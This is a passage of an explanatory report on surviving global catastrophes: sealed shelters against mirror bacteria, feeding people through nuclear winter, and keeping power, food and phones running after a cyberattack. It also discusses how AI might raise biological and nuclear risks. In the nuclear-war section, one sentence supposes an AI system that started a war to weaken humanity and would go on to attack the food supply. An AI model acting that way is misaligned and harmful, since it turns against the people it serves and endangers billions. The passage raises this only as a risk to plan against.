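One high-grade filter of the kind Horn considered lets through one particle in 2,000. If filters in series worked independently, five would be enough. Los Alamos tests of filters in series, built to contain plutonium dust, found an average reduction of 12 logs and a worst result of 10. If a trillion bacteria arrived, about one would get through at 12 logs and about a hundred at 10 logs. Horn is fairly confident that the method can reach 14 logs, but those tests did not show this. He also found no experiments on positive pressure at this level of protection,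 so he relied on his own calculations and a cleanroom expert's opinion.

Air may be easier to manage than waste, water and the movement of people. The shelter has to get rid of up to 50 litres of waste a day without any backflow. Heat can reduce the number of microbes in water by perhaps 10 logs (a factor of 10 billion), which might not be enough if the water were heavily contaminated, so Horn recommends wells that reach old groundwater. People going in or out would need to be decontaminated with vaporised hydrogen peroxide, a method that laboratories use when moving germ-free animals between cages.

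The best protective suits Horn found reduce exposure by a factor of somewhat more than 50,000, or nearly 5 logs. He wrote that an hour outside would require only 7 logs, but his assumptions about air and bacteria, with the same 1% limit, give about 9. At the worst concentrations, someone wearing such a suit would still inhale a few hundred bacteria an hour. People would have to wait for cleaner air before going outside, or rely on further protection such as decontaminated tunnels. This is a serious weakness, because somebody has to fetch food and repair the power supply.

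Horn's estimate of the material costs for six people for one year is as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Air filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Inflatable room | $10,300 |
| Water steriliser, without a well | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Solar power and batteries in a sunny place | $12,000 |
| Food | $7,200 |
| One protective suit | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator | $5,000 |
| Total | $46,400 |

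This works out at $7,733 a person, far below the prices of the private bunkers. The comparison overstates the difference, because the bunker prices cover labour and a finished product while Horn's total covers only materials. Horn's total also leaves out the building around the shelter and includes only one suit. Horn calculated the air supply for four people but divided the cost by six, assuming that a plainer room could be larger for the same price. With four occupants, the cost would be $11,000 each.

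Readers downvoted the proposal when it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*. Horn asked them why and listed possible objections for them to vote on, including that his claim about cost effectiveness was misleading. He then changed the title and agreed that the total price of materials does not show how much a shelter reduces the risk of extinction. He also wrote that most effort should go into preventing a mirror-life catastrophe, at least for now.

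Patel and colleagues reached a cautious view of similar shelters in 2025. Horn co-authored the study, so it is not an independent check on his design. They considered three kinds of attack: a fast-spreading lethal disease, a disease that infects much of the population before symptoms appear, and an organism that multiplies in the environment. They proposed filtered, positive-pressure shelters and fully enclosed suits for the third kind. One version of the shelter could fit inside an ordinary house. They concluded that physical defences were plausible, but they had assumed a swift government response and wide public compliance. They recommended stockpiling existing equipment for the fast-spreading disease, but for shelters they recommended building and testing prototypes and answering basic questions about how well they would perform.

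*The four pillars* explores an even cheaper option, in which people seal their own homes, filter the air through household insulation and raise the pressure with a furnace fan. The goal is for randomly chosen people to reach 3 to 5 logs of protection within two weeks, after a research programme costing perhaps $5–10 million a year. Horn's target is at least a billion times stricter. A home-made shelter might still save many people if the air outside were much cleaner than he feared, or if a healthy person could survive a small dose. Nobody knows whether either is true of mirror bacteria, so it is hard to say whether $100 of materials or $10,000 would be the better investment.

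### How far AI raises the risk

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. AI assistance made no significant difference on the trial's main measure. This is somewhat reassuring, but a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. It also used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have overtaken, and there is no known similar trial with 2026 models.

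The attackers who matter most for refuges are more capable than novices, because a pathogen that threatened all of humanity would probably require expertise and money as well as intent. In its June 2026 system card, which reports safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. If this assessment is right, the model could make some serious attacks easier without yet making it possible to create the kind of pathogen that would justify a refuge.

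AI could help the defence too. *The four pillars* argues that recognising a dangerous pathogen should be easier than designing one, so AI tools good enough to disguise a pathogen should also be good enough to detect it. This works only if someone collects samples and pays for the analysis. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, monitoring has to run every day, even through years without an outbreak to justify its budget.

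On this evidence, an AI-assisted attack is more likely to cause a terrible pandemic than to kill everyone, and a refuge for a few hundred people would do almost nothing to limit the harm from a pandemic. Reusable rubber respirators would do much more. A typical one filters out at least 99% of particles, costs $20 to $80 and lasts over ten years in storage. If both an infected person and someone nearby wear respirators that also filter exhaled air, exposure falls by a factor of about 10,000. *The four pillars* cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million workers would keep essential services running in the United States, and suggests that 30 million respirators could cost less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, so the plan depends on respirators cheaper than most now on sale. At $50 each, the same stockpile would cost $1.5 billion.

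## Food after a nuclear war or other loss of sunlight

Sealed rooms and respirators would help little if soot or dust reduced sunlight and crops failed. Most deaths could then come from hunger, many of them in countries that had not been bombed.

*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, cites yearly chances for three events that could dim the sun: about 0.01% for a supervolcano eruption, 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet impact and 1% for nuclear war. The figure for nuclear war is the most uncertain, and not every nuclear war would dim the sun.

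### How soot ruins harvests

Nuclear explosions over cities start fires, which can merge into firestorms. The heat carries smoke upwards, and in humid air cloud formation lifts it further. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay there for years because no rain washes it out. It absorbs sunlight, so the ground below becomes darker and colder, and rainfall drops. Plants grow more slowly in dim light and take longer to ripen in the cold, and a single frost at the wrong time can kill them. Damage to the ozone layer could also let in more ultraviolet light, which harms crops.

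Volcanic eruptions have blocked sunlight on a smaller scale. After Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, frosts struck during the growing season in Europe, the United States and China, and famines followed in several parts of the world, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. Soot from burning cities would probably rise higher than volcanic material and stay in the atmosphere longer, perhaps 10 to 15 years.

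The severe case that most food researchers use involves 150 million tonnes of soot. Rivers and colleagues describe a war between Russia and the United States that begins in May, with 4,400 explosions over cities, each equivalent to 100,000 tonnes of TNT. By the end of the second year, croplands would on average be 16°C colder and get 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. An earlier study that they cite estimated that crop production would fall by 89% and 75% of humanity would starve to death.

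Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, reached a similar figure with a different crop model. They found that calories from six major crops would fall by 85% in the worst year if farmers kept planting as they do now. The loss was 53% with 47 million tonnes of soot and 23% with 16 million tonnes. For maize alone, *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* gives losses from 7% with 5 million tonnes to 80% with 150 million, and a recovery time of 7 to 12 years.

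### How much soot would a war produce?

All these estimates start from an assumed amount of soot, and climate scientists disagree about how much would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues simulated the fire from one explosion in fine detail, then put the resulting smoke into a global climate model to represent a regional war. They found much less cooling than earlier studies. But *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that they set the explosion around a country club in Atlanta, and critics objected that a dense city would have far more to burn.

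The country-club simulation may be a poor guide to a war in which weapons hit city centres. The figure of 150 million tonnes is not a forecast either, because it is based on thousands of weapons hitting cities and the cities burning well. In their review of research on emergency food, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) list the number of weapons, the flammability of the targets and the height of the smoke among the unknowns. They consider mild sunlight loss more likely than severe loss.

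The amount of soot largely determines which foods people would need. Rivers and colleagues put crop production in 2020 at the equivalent of 3,898 million tonnes of dry food, with 4,000 kilocalories (kcal) in each kilogram. That is about 5,500 kcal a day for each of 7.72 billion people, who need at least 2,100. Losing 23% of crop production would leave about 4,200 kcal, and losing 53% about 2,600. Either would be enough for everyone if people ate most of the crops themselves and countries shared them. An 85% loss would leave only 825 kcal, so people would need new sources of food.

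### Stocks, feed and fuel

Stored food is available at once. García Martínez and colleagues put world stocks at about six months' supply, part of which goes unused in an ordinary year as a buffer against a bad harvest. Rationing would let governments save some of it for the coldest years, and they could also dry, salt or can the meat from animals that farmers could no longer feed. Higher prices would reduce waste, and their review cites an estimate that tripling food prices would cut waste after the harvest from 24–29% of food to 6–10%.

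The next step is to stop giving edible crops to animals and biofuel producers. In 2020, animals took about 2,050 kcal per person per day and biofuel about 880, which together exceed a person's minimum need. Chickens return one calorie for about every eight they eat, and cattle one for more than thirty. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 held enough calories for about 600 million people. Cattle and sheep could still eat grass and straw, which people cannot digest. Rivers and colleagues estimated that grass-fed milk could meet about 8.5% of the world's calorie needs, but it is unclear how well modern dairy cows would cope with such a poor diet.

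Diverting crops from livestock feed and biofuel to people needs little new technology, but it may be slow. In one scenario, Rivers and colleagues assume that biofuel producers switch after six months and livestock farmers after twelve, because a faster change might not be profitable. Many governments also require fuel companies to use a fixed amount of biofuel regardless of the harvest. García Martínez and colleagues recommend laws that relax these quotas in a crisis, which would make fuel crops a kind of food reserve.

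### Moving crops and clearing land

Crop relocation means changing which crops each region grows, especially by planting cold-tolerant ones in the tropics, where many fields would stay free of frost. In the 2025 study by Blouin and colleagues, the best choice of crops depended on the amount of soot. Mild cooling favoured more rice and maize, while severe cooling required many farmers to switch to crops such as rapeseed. In the severe case, relocation doubled food production in the worst years. Doubling 825 kcal gives 1,650, still below the minimum. The researchers concluded that relocation could save billions of lives but could not prevent widespread famine.

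Rivers and colleagues assumed that planting the new crops would begin after two months and that harvests would take another eight to improve. Farmers would need seed, fertiliser and advice on plants they had never grown. Seed may be the hardest of these to find. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues found in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* that many traditional local varieties would no longer suit their regions and that the best replacements often grow in another country. PreventionWeb reported that a team at Penn State University has proposed preparing "agricultural resilience kits" of fast-growing, cold-adapted seed.

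Farmers could also plant more land. *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimated that clearing shrubland and young forest could supply between 9% and 34% of the world's calorie needs within the first year. The machines for clearing land are often far from the land that would need clearing. Simple plastic greenhouses could warm some of the fields, but Rivers and colleagues' plan calls for 190 million hectares of them, and the world had about 1.3 million in 2019.

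### Seaweed

Seaweed tolerates cold water and dim light and grows on ropes near the shore. Rivers and colleagues assumed that people could start building seaweed farms after one month. They limited seaweed to 10% of what people eat, because it contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. That amount would provide as many calories as more than 700 million people need.

In a May 2025 study, Hinge and colleagues examined whether large-scale seaweed farming would be feasible and affordable with 150 million tonnes of soot in the air. They estimated that farms could produce about 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year at $0.50 a kilogram or less, and 750 million at $1 or less, according to García Martínez and colleagues. The smaller amount would cover the 10%. Drying accounts for about half the cost and would be difficult in a cold, humid climate. Indonesia, Nigeria and India ranked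 highest among the countries that could grow a lot of seaweed cheaply.

Seaweed multiplies quickly, so how fast farming can expand depends more on equipment. The plan in Rivers and colleagues' study adds 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which would use about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily. The world made about 224 tonnes a day in 2016. There is enough plastic for the rope, but manufacturers would need about 300 times as much capacity to twist it. As a precedent for fast growth, the researchers cite a seaweed industry in the South China Sea that expanded from almost nothing to 15 square kilometres in eleven years, which is less than 1% of what the plan would add in a day.

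### Sugar from wood and protein from gas

Factories can make food even where the ground is frozen. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest, but industrial plants can break it down into edible sugar. Paper mills already process wood, so engineers could convert them instead of building new plants. Rivers and colleagues assumed that conversion would begin after two months and eventually include two thirds of the world's mills. The review estimates that a day's calories would cost $0.43 to $0.91. Turning all the world's harvested wood and crop residues into sugar would in principle meet everyone's calorie needs, but not their other nutritional needs.

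Protein could come from bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Producers grow them in large tanks and dry them into a powder. In the model, production also starts after two months, but it increases more slowly than sugar production because most of the factories do not exist yet. Meeting the world's protein needs would take a few years. A day's protein would cost $0.15 to $0.25, while a full day's calories from the same powder would cost $1.65 to $2.81, so the powder is best used mainly for protein. According to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, adequate diets from resilient foods look technically possible if production increases fast enough.

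Without international trade, each resilient food in Rivers and colleagues' model fed an extra 2% to 6% of the world's population, or roughly 150 to 460 million people. Crops, greenhouses and seaweed helped most in tropical countries, and factory foods helped most elsewhere.

### A calorie budget

A simple calculation shows how closely the timing has to work. Suppose that stocks hold six months of food at 2,100 kcal per person per day, that harvests immediately fall to 825 kcal, and that countries share everything without waste. Then

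months until stocks run out = 6 × 2,100 ÷ daily shortfall

If people eat all the edible crops, the daily shortfall is 2,100 − 825 = 1,275 kcal and stocks last 9.9 months, about when the first relocated harvests arrive. If animals and biofuel plants keep using their usual 2,900 kcal, the shortfall rises to 4,175 kcal and stocks last only three months. Almost nothing new would be ready by then, so diverting those crops to people early matters more than any new food.

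The next table estimates the food supply once stocks have run out and relocated crops are growing. The first column of figures uses the doubling that Blouin and colleagues found. The second uses the 350 kcal that Rivers and colleagues attribute to relocation, which is an average over the first 53 months.

| Source, in kcal per person per day | Relocation doubles harvests | Relocation adds 350 kcal |
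|---|---|---|
| Harvests without relocation | 825 | 825 |
| Gain from relocation | 825 | 350 |
| Seaweed, at its 10% limit | 210 | 210 |
| Milk from grass and straw | 180 | 180 |
| Fish, after a 29% fall in catches | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 2,065 | 1,590 |
| Still needed from sugar, microbial protein, greenhouses and new land | 35 | 510 |

In the optimistic column, factory food is needed mainly for nutrition. In the other column, factories, greenhouses and new land have to supply about a quarter of all calories, and without them almost two billion people would go unfed.

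The budget underestimates how much food would be available in the first year, because the cold would take time to reach its worst and some harvests would still come in. It also overestimates how well food would be shared. Even if the world had enough food on average, people in a country without stocks could starve in the first few months. In Rivers and colleagues' model, this happened in Nigeria when trade stopped, because most resilient foods arrived too late to help.

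### Industry, trade and cooperation

Rivers and colleagues calculated what share of people could get 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. With no trade and no changes to the food system, the share was 15%. The table shows how it rose as they added measures.

| Measures, each row adding to the one above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed diversion of feed and fuel crops, less waste | 29% | 52% |
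| Rationing, and people fed before animals and fuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Only trade and resilient foods together fed everyone. With resilient foods but no trade, nearly a third of humanity would go hungry. Governments restricted food exports during the rice price rise of 2007–2008, the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, all far smaller shocks. Rivers and colleagues think most food trade could stop after a nuclear war unless countries had agreed beforehand to maintain it. They add that resilient foods might help keep trade going, since governments are more willing to export food when they have plenty.

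Adaptation within countries has better precedents. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from livestock and cash crops to staples, and rationing gave many poor people in Britain a better diet than before. But those countries had normal sunlight, and Britain could import food.

Rivers and colleagues call their results an upper bound on survival. Their model leaves out deaths from the explosions, continued fighting, financial collapse, and the loss of trade in fertiliser, seed and other goods. It also assumes that governments had already spent $30 million to $300 million on research, pilot plants and plans. Researchers at the charity ALLFED (Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters) produced the model and much of the other work on this subject, so few of the estimates are independent. According to ALLFED's summary of its 2025 research, which covers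 some of the problems the model omits, a war between the United States and Russia might directly destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by 25% as supply chains failed. Frozen pipes could also cut off water for more than two billion people.

Losing industry altogether would rule out most food made in factories. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* that farming with draught animals could still feed over half the world's population, but only by the fourth year.

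### What people have tested

Seaweed farms, greenhouses and microbial protein factories already exist, but nobody has tried to expand them nearly as fast as these plans require. García Martínez and colleagues recommend practical trials such as converting a paper mill to make sugar, building a protein factory around the clock, and asking many farmers to switch crops. ALLFED had to halve its budget in 2025, which is likely to make such trials harder.

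*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test of wheat, rapeseed (canola) and potatoes grown in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18–20°C, wheat produced 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the current world average, based on three well-watered pots and three with too little water. Rapeseed and potatoes also did well, but each estimate came from a single pot.

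In the chamber for temperate regions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a harvesting machine would get much less from plants lying flat. Wheat in brighter light did not collapse, and rapeseed stayed upright at both light levels. Existing crop models do not include this collapse, so they may overestimate cereal harvests in temperate countries. The results support moving crops to the tropics, but a few pots cannot show how whole fields would fare with frost, pests, ultraviolet light and inexperienced farmers.

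### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report that drew on workshops with more than 300 participants, describes several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

An AI system could contribute to a nuclear war by mistakenly reporting an attack. Analysts may not be able to tell why it did so, and people under pressure tend to trust a system that reports high confidence. Dangerous false alarms have occurred without AI. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The case shows that warning systems can fail dangerously, but not that AI makes such failures more common. A better system might prevent some of them.

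AI could also speed up decisions. If it detects threats and recommends responses within seconds, leaders may feel they have to act equally fast, with less time to check the evidence or consult anyone. They might fear that a rival with similar systems would strike first. This argument is plausible because time to think has helped people avoid disaster before, but it holds only if governments act faster instead of using the time saved to deliberate.

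A government might also attack another country's data centres or laboratories because it feared that country was about to gain a permanent military advantage from advanced AI, and the attack could escalate to nuclear war. This could happen without the AI system making an error or being near a nuclear command centre, and even if the system would never have worked. It is the most speculative of these routes, since no government is known to have started a war for this reason.

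The Federation of American Scientists gives reasons to expect these dangers but cites no case in which AI brought countries close to nuclear war. ALLFED says only that AI is "potentially already integrated" into some nuclear weapons systems and decision-making. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI adds to the risk. If AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.5%, and the wars were no more severe, preparations for feeding the survivors would be worth 50% more.

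Crops would fail in the same way whether the war began with a software error, a rushed decision or a quarrel over territory, so people would need the same seed, rope and factories. But the estimates assume that nobody would interfere with the effort to produce and distribute food. An enemy could sink grain ships or bomb paper mills, and an AI system that had started the war to weaken humanity would also have a reason to attack the food supply. Scattered farms and local stores would be harder to disrupt than a few large factories and ports, but they could not replace the trade needed to feed everyone.

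## Food, power and communications after an attack on infrastructure

After a large cyberattack, sunlight would be unaffected and crops already in the ground would keep growing. The number of people who went hungry would depend mostly on how long the electricity stayed off.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, list four possible causes of infrastructure loss: coordinated cyberattacks, solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and a pandemic so deadly that people stay away from work at power stations. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can damage electronics across a continent, though the explosion does not immediately harm people. AI could contribute to any of these causes except solar storms, most directly through cyberattacks.

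### How a power failure spreads

When the power fails, lights, lifts, electric trains and card terminals stop at once. Other services last until a battery, tank or store runs out. When Superstorm Sandy cut the power in New York in 2012, filling stations could not pump petrol from their tanks, and rationing and long queues followed, according to the *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 06*. Lorries need diesel from the same pumps. Water pressure falls when pumping stations stop, usually first in tall buildings and on high ground. Chilled food spoils within a day or so. A shop with plenty of tins may be unable to sell them because its tills do not work and its customers have no cash.

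*What are cascading disasters?* cites studies that found the capacity of diesel generators insufficient and highly unreliable as a substitute for the grid. Wide-area power failures happen about once a year somewhere in the world, and engineers usually need days or weeks to fix them. Shops hold small stocks because they rely on frequent deliveries, and *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites a forecast that people would panic buy petrol, bottled water and food during a long outage.

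The failures also make each other worse, because power stations need fuel, spare parts, telephones and staff, which all become scarcer as the outage continues. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen in a pandemic. Utilities short of staff cannot repair ordinary storm damage, and small blackouts lead to a large one, which stops the deliveries that repair crews need.

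The loss of industry affects farms later. Fertiliser factories stop immediately, but a farmer who has already spread this year's fertiliser may not notice until the next planting. An outage of a few weeks could therefore empty the shops without much harm to the harvest, unless it came when farmers needed fuel to plant or gather their crops.

Venezuela went through the early stages of such a breakdown in 2019. Its blackouts had been getting worse since 2010 and culminated in a week-long outage, according to Chatham House's *Reforming Venezuela's electricity sector*. CSIS's *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage* reports at least 21 deaths. Energy Bulletin described looting and said many of the country's 31 million residents had lost access to food, water, fuel and cash.

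### Weeks without power, or a year

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) used that blackout to test a system-dynamics model, which tracks how stocks such as fuel rise and fall over time and how a shortage of one thing affects the others. The model links five systems that bring food to people: the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They judged that it reproduced the Venezuelan events well enough to try on more extreme cases.

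In the first American case, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but everyone would probably still have enough calories if people shared food fairly. In the second, an electromagnetic pulse hits most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine.

The Venezuelan check is reasonable support for the model over about a week, but weaker evidence about an outage of several months, when people might leave the cities in large numbers or organise themselves in ways that would not appear in a short blackout. Venezuelans were also more used to power cuts than most Americans are. Fair sharing is a strong assumption too, because someone would have to find out where food was short and move it there without working phones or payments.

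### Harvests without fuel and fertiliser

If the outage were global and lasted more than a season, harvests would shrink as well. To estimate by how much, Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into small grid cells and measured how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then reduced these inputs to what farmers would have left without industry.

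In the first year, farmers still have diesel and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but they cannot irrigate with powered pumps. From the second year, they have no fuel or factory-made chemicals, only manure from working cattle and water that flows without a pump. The table shows the average loss for each crop.

| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
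| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Regions that farm intensively would lose the most. Central Europe could lose up to 75%, while Africa would lose about 26% on average because many African farmers use few industrial inputs.

The world's crops hold 5,500 kcal per person per day. If every crop suffered the worst average loss in the table, that would fall to about 2,860 kcal, still above the minimum of 2,100. But at today's rate of waste after harvest, people would get only 2,030 to 2,170 kcal. That would leave almost nothing to feed animals, make fuel or compensate for unequal sharing, and waste could easily increase without refrigeration and lorries.

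These yield estimates come from comparing places that use different amounts of fertiliser and machinery today, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a mechanised farm suddenly loses both. Oddly, the estimates show rice yields rising by more than 10% without pesticides. The model also leaves out improved crop varieties for lack of data, which Moersdorf and colleagues think makes the losses look too small. But farmers would adapt to having fewer supplies. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* quotes a comment that farm households "respond to economic incentives", and high food prices would be a reason to plant more land and waste less.

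### Food trade

Many countries could not feed themselves even from an undamaged harvest. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled trade in the same four crops by cutting each country's exports in proportion to its fall in yields. It compared infrastructure loss with a nuclear war that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the air, because the two reduce wheat yields by a similar amount in the median country.

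After infrastructure loss, most countries lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe lose 40–60%. Losses vary much more in the nuclear case, where countries such as Norway and Mongolia could lose all their wheat imports. Cold does the most damage in Canada, Russia and the United States, all major exporters, and leaves Australia as the only large exporter. A fertiliser shortage affects countries more evenly. The Russian wheat harvest falls fairly little because farmers there use less fertiliser than those in Central Europe or the United States.

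Jehn and colleagues conclude that losing sunlight would probably disrupt food trade more than losing industry would, based on how each would affect yields. They did not model the other effects of losing industry, which would come first after a cyberattack. Cranes would have no power, ships would run short of fuel, and buyers and sellers would have trouble arranging payment. A country could lose nearly all its imports for a time while grain sat in silos abroad. If a nuclear war both dimmed the sun and disabled industry, many countries would lose 70–100% of their food imports from lower yields alone.

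### Restarting the grid

Engineers call restarting a power network after a total or partial shutdown a "black start", as does UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout*. Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so operators begin with a few that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants, and use them to power nearby lines and start other stations. They reconnect customers in small groups because a sudden mismatch between supply and demand can shut the system down again.

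This worked well after the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Spain had restored 55% of its supply a little over ten hours after the failure. But the cause was technical, so engineers could rely on their control systems as they restarted. After a cyberattack they would need to work out which computers the intruder still controlled, because the intruder might otherwise turn the power off again.

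Manual operation is one way around this problem. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid left about 225,000 people without power for six hours, according to *Microgrid Resilience* (2019). Crews travelled to substations and operated the switches by hand. A second attack in 2016 had a smaller effect, according to *A Comprehensive Metric for Resilience Evaluation of Power Distribution Systems* (2025). Other countries could operate their grids by hand only if their utilities kept switches that work without a computer and enough people who know how to use them. Both become harder to justify in an ordinary year's budget as utilities automate more of the grid.

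Broken equipment would take far longer to fix than a switch in the wrong position. A utility without spares could wait 12 to 24 months for a large transformer, because manufacturers build many of them to order. A physical attack on a Californian substation in 2013 disabled 17 transformers, and the repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. Software can also damage machinery, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian centrifuges, though a cyberattack might leave transformers unharmed.

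Utilities could keep spare transformers, agree to share them and buy more standard designs. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of $20 billion for protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, and suggest about $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattacks would add to the cost.

### Diesel, sunlight and wood

Until the grid returns, essential services need their own power. Many waterworks have diesel generators with fuel for several days. More fuel would keep them running longer, but the generators eventually wear out. Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, estimate that such a generator lasts around 3,000 hours of continuous use, or about four months. Portable generators last between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, or six to twelve weeks.

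Solar panels with batteries avoid the fuel problem. But most rooftop systems shut down when the grid fails, so that they do not send current into lines that repair crews think are dead. To keep running, they need equipment that disconnects the building from the grid and powers it separately. A microgrid does this for a whole site or neighbourhood. It would also need to run without the internet, since an attacker who could reach the grid's computers might also reach the microgrid's controls.

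People can also make fuel from wood. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and methane that a petrol engine can use. Swedish drivers ran cars on this gas during the Second World War. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024), in *Wood Gasification*, estimated that wood gas, more efficient use of vehicles and lower food consumption could together stretch the world's fuel stocks from an average of 195 days to 757. Diesel would run out first in every scenario they considered.

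Williams and colleagues tested whether an ordinary car could supply electricity. They took a 2004 Ford Falcon, removed its rear wheels and connected one driving hub to a generator. The car produced a steady 20 kilowatts. They also connected it to a woodchipper, to see how much energy it would spend preparing its own fuel. Burning 0.96 megajoules of petrol produced chips that held 7 megajoules. About half of that would survive conversion to gas, so

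energy returned = 3.5 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 3.7 times the energy spent on chipping

The car ran on petrol throughout and nobody turned these chips into gas, so the test did not cover the whole process. It was also short and used only one car, so it provides little evidence of how well engines would last over months of use. Gas from wood contains less energy than petrol, and the carbon monoxide in it is poisonous, so operators would need ventilation and training.

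In theory, the method could power the world's water and sanitation systems, which use 4% of global electricity. Williams and colleagues calculated that this would take 9.6 million cars to generate power and another 3.5 million to chip wood. They expect about 41 million suitable older cars to be in working order, but there are slightly too few woodchippers (3.2 million). Stocks of engine oil would last three to five months, or perhaps 47 to 100 months if people salvaged oil from other vehicles and changed it less often.

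The main difficulty is time, because almost no gasifiers exist today and Williams and colleagues expect that building enough would take about seven months. A waterworks with a week of diesel would run out long before then. Wood gas could take over from generators as they wore out, but only if someone had kept the generators fueled until then. Williams and colleagues also assume that parts and workers can reach the places that need them.

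### Farming with fewer inputs

Diesel matters more on farms than in cars because tractors and harvesters depend on it. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's above-ground diesel stocks are equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the stocks would last about 16 months if farms received all of them. But lorries, ships and generators would also need this fuel, so a government that wanted a second harvest would have to start rationing in the first days.

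After that, farmers would need animals to work their fields. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one working cow or ox can manage five hectares. At that rate, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million cattle, a fifth of the 1.44 billion alive in 2014. But most cattle have never pulled a plough, and few modern farms own one that an animal could pull.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* suggests that everyone could still be fed despite lower yields. Farmers would plant many more legumes, such as beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and spread wood ash to replace phosphorus and potassium. People would waste less food and eat crops that now go to animals and biofuel. Farming more land, fishing from wind-powered boats and extracting calories from crop residues could also, in theory, raise the supply to several times what everyone needs.

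A rough calculation shows how much this depends on distribution. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare per year. At 4,000 kcal per kilogram, one hectare would feed nearly seven people, and eight billion people would need about 1.2 billion hectares. The world has that much cropland, but if a quarter of the food went to waste, they would need almost 1.6 billion hectares, which is about all there is.

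Few of these steps have been tested under realistic conditions. Denkenberger and colleagues recommend testing written instructions on people who have never farmed by hand, and finding out how quickly workshops could make hand tools and carts. Factory-made resilient foods would mostly be unavailable.

### When the phones stopped in Spain and Portugal

All these plans depend on people being able to communicate, which quickly became difficult during the Iberian blackout. When the power failed at 12:33 Spanish time, mobile sites with no backup went down immediately, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. The rest switched to batteries or generators while worried customers made more calls than usual.

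Within half an hour, the share of users without service had risen sharply as small sites with weak batteries failed. GSMA found that about 12% of users on the most affected network had no service after two hours. The outage worsened through the afternoon and evening as backup power ran down. The Star's *How power outages impact telecom networks* (2025) explains that many base stations have batteries that last only a few hours. Service returned sooner in Porto than in Lisbon because the grid operator had restarted the north of the country first.

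The Portuguese operator MEO, which had invested heavily in backup batteries, did better than its rivals in the blackout, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025). INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the head of Portugal's communications regulator acknowledged that operators' backup systems had not been ready for such an event. A few days later, Telefónica had only 95% of its Spanish mobile network working, according to TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*.

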